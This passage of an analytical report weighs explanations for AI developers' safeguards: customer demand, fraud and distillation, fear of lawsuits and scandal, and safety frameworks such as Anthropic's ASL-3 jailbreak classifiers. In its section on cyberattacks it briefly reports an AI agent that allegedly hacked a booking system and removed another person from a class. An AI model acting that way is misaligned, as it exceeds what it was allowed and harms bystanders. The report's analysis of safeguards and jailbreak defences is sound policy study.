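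Buyers objected immediately. On 10 June, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) cited a report by The Verge that Microsoft was restricting its staff's use of the model. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* says Microsoft was worried that customer data and company secrets might reach a rival if Anthropic's systems flagged them. Meanwhile, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub was selling access to the same model. GitHub (2026) told its customers that Fable 5, unlike other Claude models, required data retention to run Anthropic's safety classifiers.

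Anthropic's later *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific difficulties that regulated firms had. A bank that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data has to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow Anthropic's reviewers to see them.

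Anthropic's lost sales are hard to estimate, partly because GitHub suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, following an announcement by Anthropic. According to headlines carried by TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, the wider shutdown was due to US government orders and the model later returned. Weak business use that month may therefore have had nothing to do with data retention.

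*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 20 August that Anthropic would let business customers hold the 30-day record in their own cloud storage. Anthropic announced this on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

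Under the scheme, a customer can keep the record in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. They send what they find to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, as saying that the banks had helped to shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them". Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, though customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

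The scheme was not ready on 1 September. Until it was, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later extended the offer to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The original rule still applies to everyone else. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy for this class of model, keeps 30-day retention as the default.

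### What gave way and what survived

| | Rule of 9 June | Interim offer from 1 September | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Nobody | The customer, if it chooses |
| Automated search across many requests | Yes | No stored record to search | Yes |
| Who examines a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | No stored conversation to examine | The customer's own staff, if it chooses |

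Customer demand can't explain why the rule existed, because the customers it affected had already chosen the opposite. It also doesn't explain why the rule applied to every model above a certain level of ability on every platform, which is the coverage predicted for a safety framework in the earlier table. Customers did influence how strict the safeguard was, by changing who held the data and who could read it.

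Anthropic kept the monitoring, which is evidence that it wanted it for some reason besides pleasing buyers. The easiest way to satisfy a bank that objected to data retention would have been to give it zero retention permanently. Anthropic instead designed a new system for storing the data elsewhere and offered it free of charge. As Popular AI explains, where a compulsory copy is kept is a separate question from whether there is one, and Anthropic compromised only on the location.

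But some of the monitoring also benefits customers. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. It also says businesses already monitor their staff and want help doing the same for AI agents. Once the data stays in-house, a bank may well want the monitoring for itself. The fact that the monitoring remains is therefore weaker evidence of concern for third parties than it would be if customers gained nothing from it.

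The redesign also moved the safeguard towards harms that customers bear. A company has more reason to act on a warning that someone has stolen its password than on a warning that one of its own profitable projects endangers strangers. Under the new scheme, the company's staff may be the only people who read the warning about the project. Anthropic can still act through its automated enforcement, and the customers it consulted are closely supervised firms for which such a project is unlikely. Still, the shift fits the externality test, which predicts that buyers will push safeguards towards the harms they bear themselves.

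The interim offer was the larger concession. Anthropic had argued that effective detection requires stored data, and then let eligible customers go without storage for weeks or months. Classifiers still checked each exchange as it happened, but Anthropic could not search those customers' exchanges for patterns over time, which was the reason for the June rule. It may have judged that a vetted customer posed little risk for a limited period, although stolen credentials are as dangerous at a bank as anywhere else. It limited the offer to customers' internal business applications and reserved the right to withdraw it. Or it may not have wanted to lose those customers before the new system was ready. The second explanation will be much more plausible if the interim offer is still running long after the replacement is widely available.

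Competition probably affected the timing. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses and places it after OpenAI's move. Complaints from businesses carry more weight when those businesses can switch to a competitor. However, Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies and is unlikely to have done so in the few weeks after OpenAI acted, so OpenAI's move may have sped up the announcement without prompting the work behind it.

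### Abuse as a cost to the developer

Monitoring also saves developers money, so they have a reason to do it even if customers don't ask for it. A fraudster who pays with a stolen card leaves the developer with the computing bill. Someone who opens hundreds of free accounts uses computing the developer could have sold, a loss that is greatest when capacity is short. If a thief takes over a customer's account, the customer will dispute the charges.

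Suppose, again with invented figures, that checking a new user's identity costs $3, including the profit lost from honest users who give up, and that a fraudulent account costs the developer $200 on average. The check pays for itself if more than 1.5 per cent of new accounts are fraudulent. If one applicant in ten million wants to make a biological weapon, that person adds almost nothing to the developer's fraud losses, so the calculation gives the developer no reason to look for them.

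Fraud explains little of the June retention rule. A developer trying to limit fraud should put its strictest controls on free and cheap accounts, but the rule changed nothing for consumers. It affected businesses with negotiated privacy terms, which are unlikely to be the main source of unpaid bills. Fraud may explain much of developers' monitoring of ordinary accounts, though.

Distillation is harder to classify. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that, in everyday use, the word means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival that distils a developer's model without permission gets some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of the answers. If the rival pays for every token, the developer loses no usage fees but faces a stronger competitor.

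In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distillation on an industrial scale. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach. Checking accounts one at a time might therefore reveal nothing, so catching distillation requires searching across accounts, which Anthropic later gave as its reason for keeping business data. The June rule could have served to detect distillation too, although Anthropic's explanation of it concentrates on cyberattacks and other misuse.

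Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives both commercial and safety reasons for preventing distillation. Competitors can use it to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and the copies lack the original's safeguards, so they could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A company protecting its lead would guard whatever rivals, including American ones, most want to copy, such as programming skill, whereas a company worried about unsafe copies would concentrate on models with dangerous abilities. In practice, the most capable models are usually also the most dangerous, so the two motives are hard to tell apart.

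How much harm distillation does is disputed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much it adds to the threat before imposing new restrictions. Evidence that distillation adds little would weaken the commercial and safety explanations about equally, because both assume that copying works.

In July 2026 a cheap Chinese model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the best American ones, and the US government considered action against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and that a ban would do little to stop the real threat and would shield American developers. He declined to support a restriction that he acknowledged would help companies like Anthropic.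 This is mild evidence that commercial advantage doesn't settle every position the company takes, but Anthropic gave up little by making the statement. An executive's direct assurance that distillation was no great commercial threat would deserve similar caution, since a company that wanted its restrictions to look like security measures would have reason to give one.

### Two hard cases

Some developers check the identity of customers who want to use a model through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Almost every explanation for safeguards predicts this check, because it stops people paying with stolen cards, makes it much harder to open 24,000 false accounts, reassures corporate buyers and gives investigators a name if someone attempts serious harm.

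An analyst can learn more from how a check is designed than from the fact that it exists. A check meant to prevent fraud can end once a customer has a good payment record, and it need not distinguish between models. A check meant to prevent catastrophic misuse should apply to the models or functions with dangerous abilities, however much the customer spends, and the developer should ask what the customer intends to do with them. To stop distillation, a developer would need to know who owns the customer and whether the owner trains models. Many real checks will combine these features, and the analyst can then ask which of them the developer waives for a customer it wants to win.

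In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in regions it does not support, including China. It already refused to serve those regions, but firms based there were getting round the rule through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the ban could affect. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argues that the law in places like China can compel firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. It also gave distillation as a reason.

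Customer demand is a poor explanation for the ban, which turned paying customers away. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions. Preventing ordinary fraud is no better an explanation, since a large company's ownership is a poor predictor of whether it pays its bills. Preventing copying is a more plausible motive, since some of the barred firms build competing models. But that motive alone doesn't explain why the ban covers a Chinese-owned retailer and not an American AI developer.

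The ban's scope fits the security argument more closely. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports an executive as saying that the aim was to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of the technology, and adds that no American AI company had restricted sales in this way before. But the ban would also have pleased officials in Washington, who can regulate Anthropic and buy from it, and a rule designed to please them would cover much the same companies. The choice of companies therefore can't show which explanation is right, though how long the ban lasts might. If relations between the American and Chinese governments improved and Anthropic quietly readmitted Chinese-owned firms while the laws it objected to stayed in force, a wish to please Washington would become the more likely explanation.

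## Testing for fear of scandal and of lawsuits

Customer demand gives a developer little reason to protect strangers, but strangers can sue, and reporters can tell their stories. Fear of lawsuits or bad press could produce safeguards that no buyer asked for. The two fears are hard to separate because a lawsuit over a child's death is also news, and the coverage can prompt other families to call a lawyer.

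### When a precaution pays for itself

American courts judge most accidents by the standard of negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it.

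Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the idea into a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the loss, L:

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P here is how much the precaution lowers the probability. A company can use the same formula to decide how much to spend on avoiding lawsuits, if L is what the company would have to pay rather than what everyone would lose.

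In a hypothetical case, a $20 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $500 million judgment from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. This reduces the expected loss by $30 million, so the safeguard pays for itself even if no customer wants it and the company has no safety framework. If victims found it so hard to prove their case that both chances were a third as high, the safeguard would save only $10 million, which is less than it costs.

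When the harm is very large, a safeguard can be worth much less to the company than to society. A $1 billion safeguard that halves a 0.1 per cent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe saves society $2.5 billion on average, so a court applying the formula would expect the company to install it. But a company able to pay only $1 trillion would save $0.5 billion on average, so it would lose money by installing the safeguard. The safeguard pays only for a company with more than $2 trillion to lose. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the law of civil wrongs can't give a company a financial reason to avoid harms that exceed its own worth. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think full liability would be unfair, which weakens the incentive further.

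The legal standard affects which safeguards are worth having. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports law professor Ryan Calo's view that courts are unlikely to apply this standard to AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, and a precaution would reduce both the chance of harm and the chance of a court finding the company at fault if harm occurred. Fear of lawsuits should therefore lead companies to favour safeguards they can document and show to a jury.

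### Whether developers could pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay what it owes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they would have needed money from investors who might have preferred to leave. Those figures are from 2025, and both companies have grown a great deal since.

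Trout had previously argued that judgment-proofness was the main flaw in the industry's incentives, and describes the new conclusion as a surprise. The new conclusion is compatible with the trillion-dollar example, because a $5 trillion loss is 250 times larger than the loss Trout tested. A large developer can pay for the harms that people have sued over so far, but no developer could pay for the worst harms described in its safety framework.

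Trout thinks other factors distort developers' incentives at least as much. A startup that falls behind its rivals may lose its investors long before a rare catastrophe leads to a lawsuit, so its managers worry more about falling behind. Safety research costs money upfront, and competitors can copy the results. Startup founders also tend to be overconfident.

Reputation is a further problem because developers share it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public turned against the whole American nuclear industry. An AI disaster could turn the public against all AI developers, so much of the harm from one developer's carelessness would fall on its competitors. Fear of scandal should therefore work better when one company would be blamed than when the blame would spread. The nuclear case also shows how closely lawsuits and publicity are connected. When the plant's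 owner sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is indirect. It includes press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on how to control future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. None of this measures how much a greater fear of lawsuits would change developers' behaviour. Trout also works for an AI insurer and proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that many incentives need correcting.

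Insurance can weaken the fear of lawsuits by making someone else pay, or strengthen it if the insurer demands precautions. Trout reports that existing policies probably cover most of the harm AI has done so far, such as chatbots inventing facts, but that more insurers are now adding exclusions for AI. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers must pay for excluded harm themselves, which should give them more reason to prevent it. An analyst who suspects that an insurer was behind a safeguard can check whether the policy required it, or whether the developer added it shortly before a renewal. A company's prospectus may also mention risks it could not insure.

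### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI runs a service on which people chat with fictional characters and imitations of real people. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked with one of its chatbots for months. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes the company's post of 23 October, which offered condolences and linked to a list of new safety features, including one that detected words related to suicide.

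Texas families filed a second suit on 9 December, according to RetailWire's *Character.AI Releases New Safety Features After Facing Second Lawsuit* (2024). They alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and hinted that killing his parents would be acceptable. Three days later, Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported another round of safety features.

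The largest change came almost a year later, on 29 October 2025, when the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, lists the pressures on the company at the time. It faced several lawsuits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was asking seven companies how their chatbots affected children. Earlier that month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a chatbot on the service that imitated the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had held more than 3,000 conversations. The day before the company's announcement, two US senators had announced a bill on the subject.

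Both rounds of safety changes in 2024 followed a lawsuit. The second came only three days after the suit, which is very little time to design and test a safety feature, so the suit may explain the timing of the announcement better than the decision to do the work. The first suit is a poor explanation for the timing of the ban, which came a year later. The company's statement, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025), gave more recent news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. Futurism pointed out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research.

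Other observers drew different conclusions from the same dates. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) credits lawmakers and lawsuits, while KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* credits political pressure and news reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested lawyers had become involved. The dates can't show which pressure was responsible, because every kind was present by October 2025.

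The strictness of the ban is a little more informative. SiliconANGLE expected about 10 per cent of the service's 20 million users to leave. Fear of lawsuits should in general produce precautions about as strict as competitors', and the company said it was going further than they were. But several families are already suing the company, so the P in its formula is larger than its competitors' and it has reason to do more. The ban's coverage fits fear of lawsuits, fear of scandal and regulation equally well, since all three concerned minors. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the features that made users emotionally dependent remained in place and affected adults too.

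Character.AI was not one of the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, so there is little reason to think such a promise explains its safeguards. The company's internal documents might have provided a better explanation, but in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits, and a settlement usually ends the plaintiffs' chance to make a company's records public at trial. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings.

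### OpenAI's parental controls

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court on 26 August 2025. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents them, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam to take his own life and helped him plan it. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Its response to the suit overlapped with its dealings with US state attorneys general.

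| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Adam Raine dies |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
| 26 August | The Raines sue, and OpenAI publishes a post on safeguards it hopes to improve |
| 2 September | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety |
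| 29 September | OpenAI launches the controls |
| 28 October | Delaware's attorney general agrees not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring |

OpenAI made its promise a week after the suit, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) notes that the suit followed a string of reports about heavy users who had engaged in harmful behaviour. OpenAI also says that it was already working on the problem, and its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) dates the start of its work on family features to "earlier this year". If that is right, the suit may have brought the launch forward, but OpenAI would have added some controls without it. A product plan from before August would be strong evidence of this, and the Raines' lawyers may be able to obtain one. The company's statement is much weaker evidence, because OpenAI had every reason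 to say that it hadn't needed a lawsuit to act.

The two attorneys general had unusual leverage over OpenAI because it needed their approval to restructure its business. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that the attorneys general met OpenAI's legal team in the week of their letter. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote. The letter can't have prompted a promise that OpenAI had made three days earlier, but Delaware had been reviewing the restructuring since October 2024, so OpenAI had known for months that it had to satisfy these officials. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI says that both of them helped inform its approach.

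Delaware attached conditions to its approval, which are listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One gives OpenAI's safety committee the power to halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If OpenAI later delayed a model that had not crossed any threshold, the delay might therefore be partly due to this agreement over corporate structure.

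Different parts of the controls point to different pressures. OpenAI alerts parents when it detects signs that a teenager is in acute distress, which closely matches the Raines' complaint. Its limits on romantic and sexual roleplay on linked teenage accounts have less to do with Adam Raine's death than with the letter from the 44 attorneys general, who objected to chatbots that flirted with children. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, a feature many families might want regardless of the lawsuit or the letter.

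Coverage was the weakest part at launch, because the controls worked only if a parent and a teenager agreed to link their accounts. The teenager could later unlink them, though OpenAI would tell the parent. A company that cared only about its position in court might accept this, because it could tell a jury that it had offered protection. But OpenAI also said it was building a system to estimate users' ages and apply the teenage settings automatically. It later said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it would keep building on the controls and would let adults name a contact to alert. Fear of lawsuits should lead a company to maintain its safeguards, but so could fear of scandal while public attention lasts. That attention had not faded by the summer of 2026, when Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI.

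### Grok's image tools

On 9 January 2026, Nolan reported that Elon Musk had restricted the image tools of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. The restriction was a reaction to a wave of deepfakes, or realistic fake images, that showed women and children without their consent, rather than a precaution taken at launch.

Demand from Grok's users can't explain the restriction, because users had made the images and most of the victims were other people. Fear of lawsuits and fear of scandal can both explain it. A woman who recognises herself in a fake image knows that she is a victim and may know which tool produced it, and few stories embarrass a company more than one about sexual images of children. Regulation could also explain the restriction. According to Axios, the US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated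 ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report.

Where xAI applied the limits could help separate these explanations. Grok answers many requests in public on the social network X, where reporters can easily find the results. A company that feared scandal would set the strictest limits there and looser ones in private conversations, while a company that feared lawsuits would set similar limits in both, since someone can make an image in private and then send it to the victim's classmates.

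### Telling the two fears apart

When a developer adds a safeguard in the week after a widely reported lawsuit, fear of scandal and fear of lawsuits explain the timing about equally well, so the timing does little to show which motive was behind it. To distinguish them better, an analyst needs an event that carried one risk but little of the other.

The Epstein chatbot is close to a case of scandal without the risk of a lawsuit. The reporter who tested it was an adult posing as a child, so her conversation injured nobody who could sue. Character.AI still took it down, along with several others the journalists had flagged. But removing a few chatbots is a small step, and the company may simply have agreed that they broke its rules.

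Meta's chatbots are a larger example. Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that company guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the examples inaccurate and said it had removed them. It later limited what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers and announced parental controls. The reported pressure on Meta came from journalists and attorneys general, not from a prominent wrongful-death suit like the Raines'. A company doesn't seem to need such a suit to add such safeguards, although the attorneys general had threatened legal consequences.

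Copyright comes closer to isolating legal risk. Publishers can sue for large sums, but few people are shocked when a chatbot recites a song lyric. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports an allegation that OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm. If accurate, this suggests that OpenAI was stricter where it expected to be sued. Another possible reason is that it is easier to recognise a request for a known song than to judge whether someone in distress needs help or a refusal.

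In many cases, an analyst won't be able to separate fear of scandal from fear of lawsuits. A company's lawyers and its press office may both ask for the same safeguard, and either request might have been enough. The analyst can then give the two motives a single combined probability and concentrate on separating them from the safety framework, which is much easier.

### The subject-matter test

People can sue only if they know someone has harmed them and can connect the harm to a defendant. This is often difficult for the risks that most safety frameworks cover: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The kind of harm a safeguard is meant to prevent is therefore evidence about why the developer added it.

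| Harm | Can victims identify themselves and the developer? | Do safety frameworks usually cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | Yes, through the victim's family and saved conversations | No |
| Sexual images of real people | Often | No |
| Theft or sabotage by hackers using a model | Sometimes | Yes, if severe |
| An attack with a biological weapon | Only afterwards, and the developer may be unable to pay | Yes |
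| An AI system that escapes control | Depends on what it damages | Yes |

The Character.AI, OpenAI and Grok safeguards all belong in the first two rows, so safety frameworks are an unlikely explanation for any of them. They are a more likely explanation for a biological-weapons filter. No victim of an AI-assisted biological attack has sued a developer, and the losses from a large attack could exceed anything a developer could pay, so under the formula a developer has less reason to install an expensive filter than society would want. Fear of scandal could still explain such a filter, because an attack would make news worldwide.

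Cyberattacks are in between. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who loses her bank password to a thief and never learns that an AI model was involved. But a company that is attacked can investigate, and victims become easier to find as AI agents start to act on their own. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test will become less reliable for cyberattacks and loss of control if such cases reach the courts more often.

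Safety frameworks can also increase a developer's legal risk. A company is generally liable only for harms it could have foreseen, so, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, a developer that publicly acknowledges the danger of serious misuse makes it harder to argue later that the misuse was unforeseeable. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force for this reason. If most developers install a biological-weapons filter because their frameworks call for one, the last developer without a filter has a legal reason to add it. An analyst should therefore ask who adopted a safeguard first, because fear of lawsuits better explains why later companies adopted it than why the first one did.

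### How the law blurs the evidence

Under the US federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair that a company made after an accident to prove that it was negligent or that its product was defective. They can use it for some other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. The rule exists so that companies don't leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would be used against them. A safeguard added soon after a lawsuit is therefore not an admission of fault, and it signals less than it seems to, since the company could add it at little legal risk.

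The second suit against Character.AI was in federal court, where this rule applies. The Raines sued in a California state court. Their suit includes a claim of strict liability for a defective product, and the state's supreme court decided in 1974 that California's version of the rule does not apply to such claims. OpenAI's parental controls may therefore have slightly increased its risk in that case while reducing the risk of new suits.

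A company's public promises can also create legal risk. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't apply may have deceived its customers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded information from both companies, including documents on their safeguards, over possible violations of consumer protection law. Later in October 2026, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that Anthropic expected possible changes to the design of its models. The demands don't establish that either company deceived anyone.

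The risk of a deception claim can change a developer's reason for having a safeguard. A developer may add monitoring because its framework calls for it, announce the monitoring, and then keep it partly because its lawyers fear a claim if the product doesn't match the announcement. California's legal duty to follow a published framework is a different pressure with a similar effect. The risk of a claim also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break and less informative to an analyst.

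Antitrust law can instead push developers away from caution. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for slower AI development as an unlawful agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

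The suit gives developers a legal reason to avoid delaying releases together, or appearing to. A company that holds back a model because it expects its rivals to do the same is legally safer if it attributes the delay to its own test results. A company's statement that test results caused a delay is therefore weak evidence that its rivals' plans played no part.

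## Testing for the pull of a framework or a law

When a developer says that its own test results led it to add a safeguard, it is crediting its safety framework, and an analyst can check the claim. If a framework really changed what a company did, it should have left four traces:

- a capability threshold that the company wrote down before it tested the model
- a test result that crosses the threshold, or comes too close to rule that out
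- a safeguard that matches what the framework calls for at that threshold
- a decision that the people in charge would otherwise have avoided.

A company that only wanted to please its customers could also write a threshold, run a test and install a matching filter. Finding these is therefore weak evidence that a framework led to the safeguard, though their absence would be strong evidence that it did not, as with any hoop test. A decision that executives would otherwise have avoided is much better evidence, but outsiders seldom learn what executives would have preferred.

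### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had. It had trained those models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists what it added for Opus 4, including real-time misuse classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

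Anthropic set the threshold and planned the safeguards before it introduced the classifiers in May 2025. In October 2024 it published a non-binding description of its future ASL-3 safeguards, which is on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The description included real-time classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring behind them, and a vetting process for customers who needed looser settings. The May 2025 classifiers follow this plan closely. A scandal or a contract in the spring of 2025 therefore can't explain why Anthropic set out to build them, though it might have affected the date.

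The test result is less clear, because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Its policy required stronger protections if a model reached the threshold or if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy full-time at Anthropic from January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. On that account, the policy obliged Anthropic to act. But the company's announcement calls the decision proactive and says the policy "allows" it to err on the side of caution. If the policy only gave permission, something else must explain why Anthropic acted.

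Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that the company chose to prepare these protections even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them. The practical reason Anthropic gave was that starting early let it refine the protections before it needed them.

The classifiers match the written standard well. Anthropic designed them to stop a model from guiding someone through the long process of making a weapon, not to block single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. They also target universal jailbreaks, which are methods that repeatedly get past the safeguards.

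At the same launch, Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 protections. Both models faced much the same customers, regulators and reporters. If business customers had wanted a weapons filter as a mark of quality, Anthropic would have had reason to put it on Sonnet 4 too. A policy of matching protections to capability explains the difference more easily. Fear of scandal or lawsuits could also explain part of it, since a less capable model was less likely to help anyone make a weapon.

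The security controls match the standard less convincingly, because Anthropic changed the standard eight days before the launch. The earlier text didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to show that a skilled employee couldn't steal the weights. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from that month, accused the company of retreating just as the stricter level took effect.

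Anthropic gives its defence in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It says the biological danger it had in mind came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through a theft. The argument is reasonable, and it has no bearing on the classifiers. But if a company rewrites a requirement a week before measuring itself against it, meeting the requirement is weak evidence that the requirement had any effect.

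### Would Anthropic have built the classifiers anyway?

Karnofsky provides the most direct evidence that the policy made a difference. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic "would not have achieved" the level of jailbreak resistance its models have for the uses the classifiers target.

He also explains that a filter that is hard to evade needs many departments to cooperate. Engineers have to build it into the product and keep its running costs low, other staff have to handle complaints and decide which customers get exemptions, and cloud companies that resell the model have to run the same filter. Most of these people have other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal backed by the leadership, only some would have made the effort and the filter would have been weak. He adds that when someone proposed loosening the classifiers, colleagues often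 pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report on the safeguards.

Karnofsky was there and describes a specific mechanism, which makes his account better evidence than a launch announcement. He also helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he has a reason to think they work. But his post mostly criticizes the old policy, and he says he is unsure whether the filter was worth all the effort. An internal plan from 2024 that gave the classifiers low priority until the policy changed that would be stronger evidence than anyone's recollection.

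Karnofsky's account also links two explanations that the earlier table kept apart. He expected such policies to work partly because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly set for itself. The policy would then have no force unless the company cared about its reputation, and that concern would not be directed at jailbreaks without the policy, so both would be but-for causes.

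The protections were a moderate burden. Anthropic reported some extra computing and occasional false positives, in which the classifier blocks harmless questions. It also said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Nine months after the launch, Karnofsky found no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large controlled trial. A company looking for an excuse to drop the protections could have cited this finding, but they were still in place.

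### The wider biology filter on Fable 5

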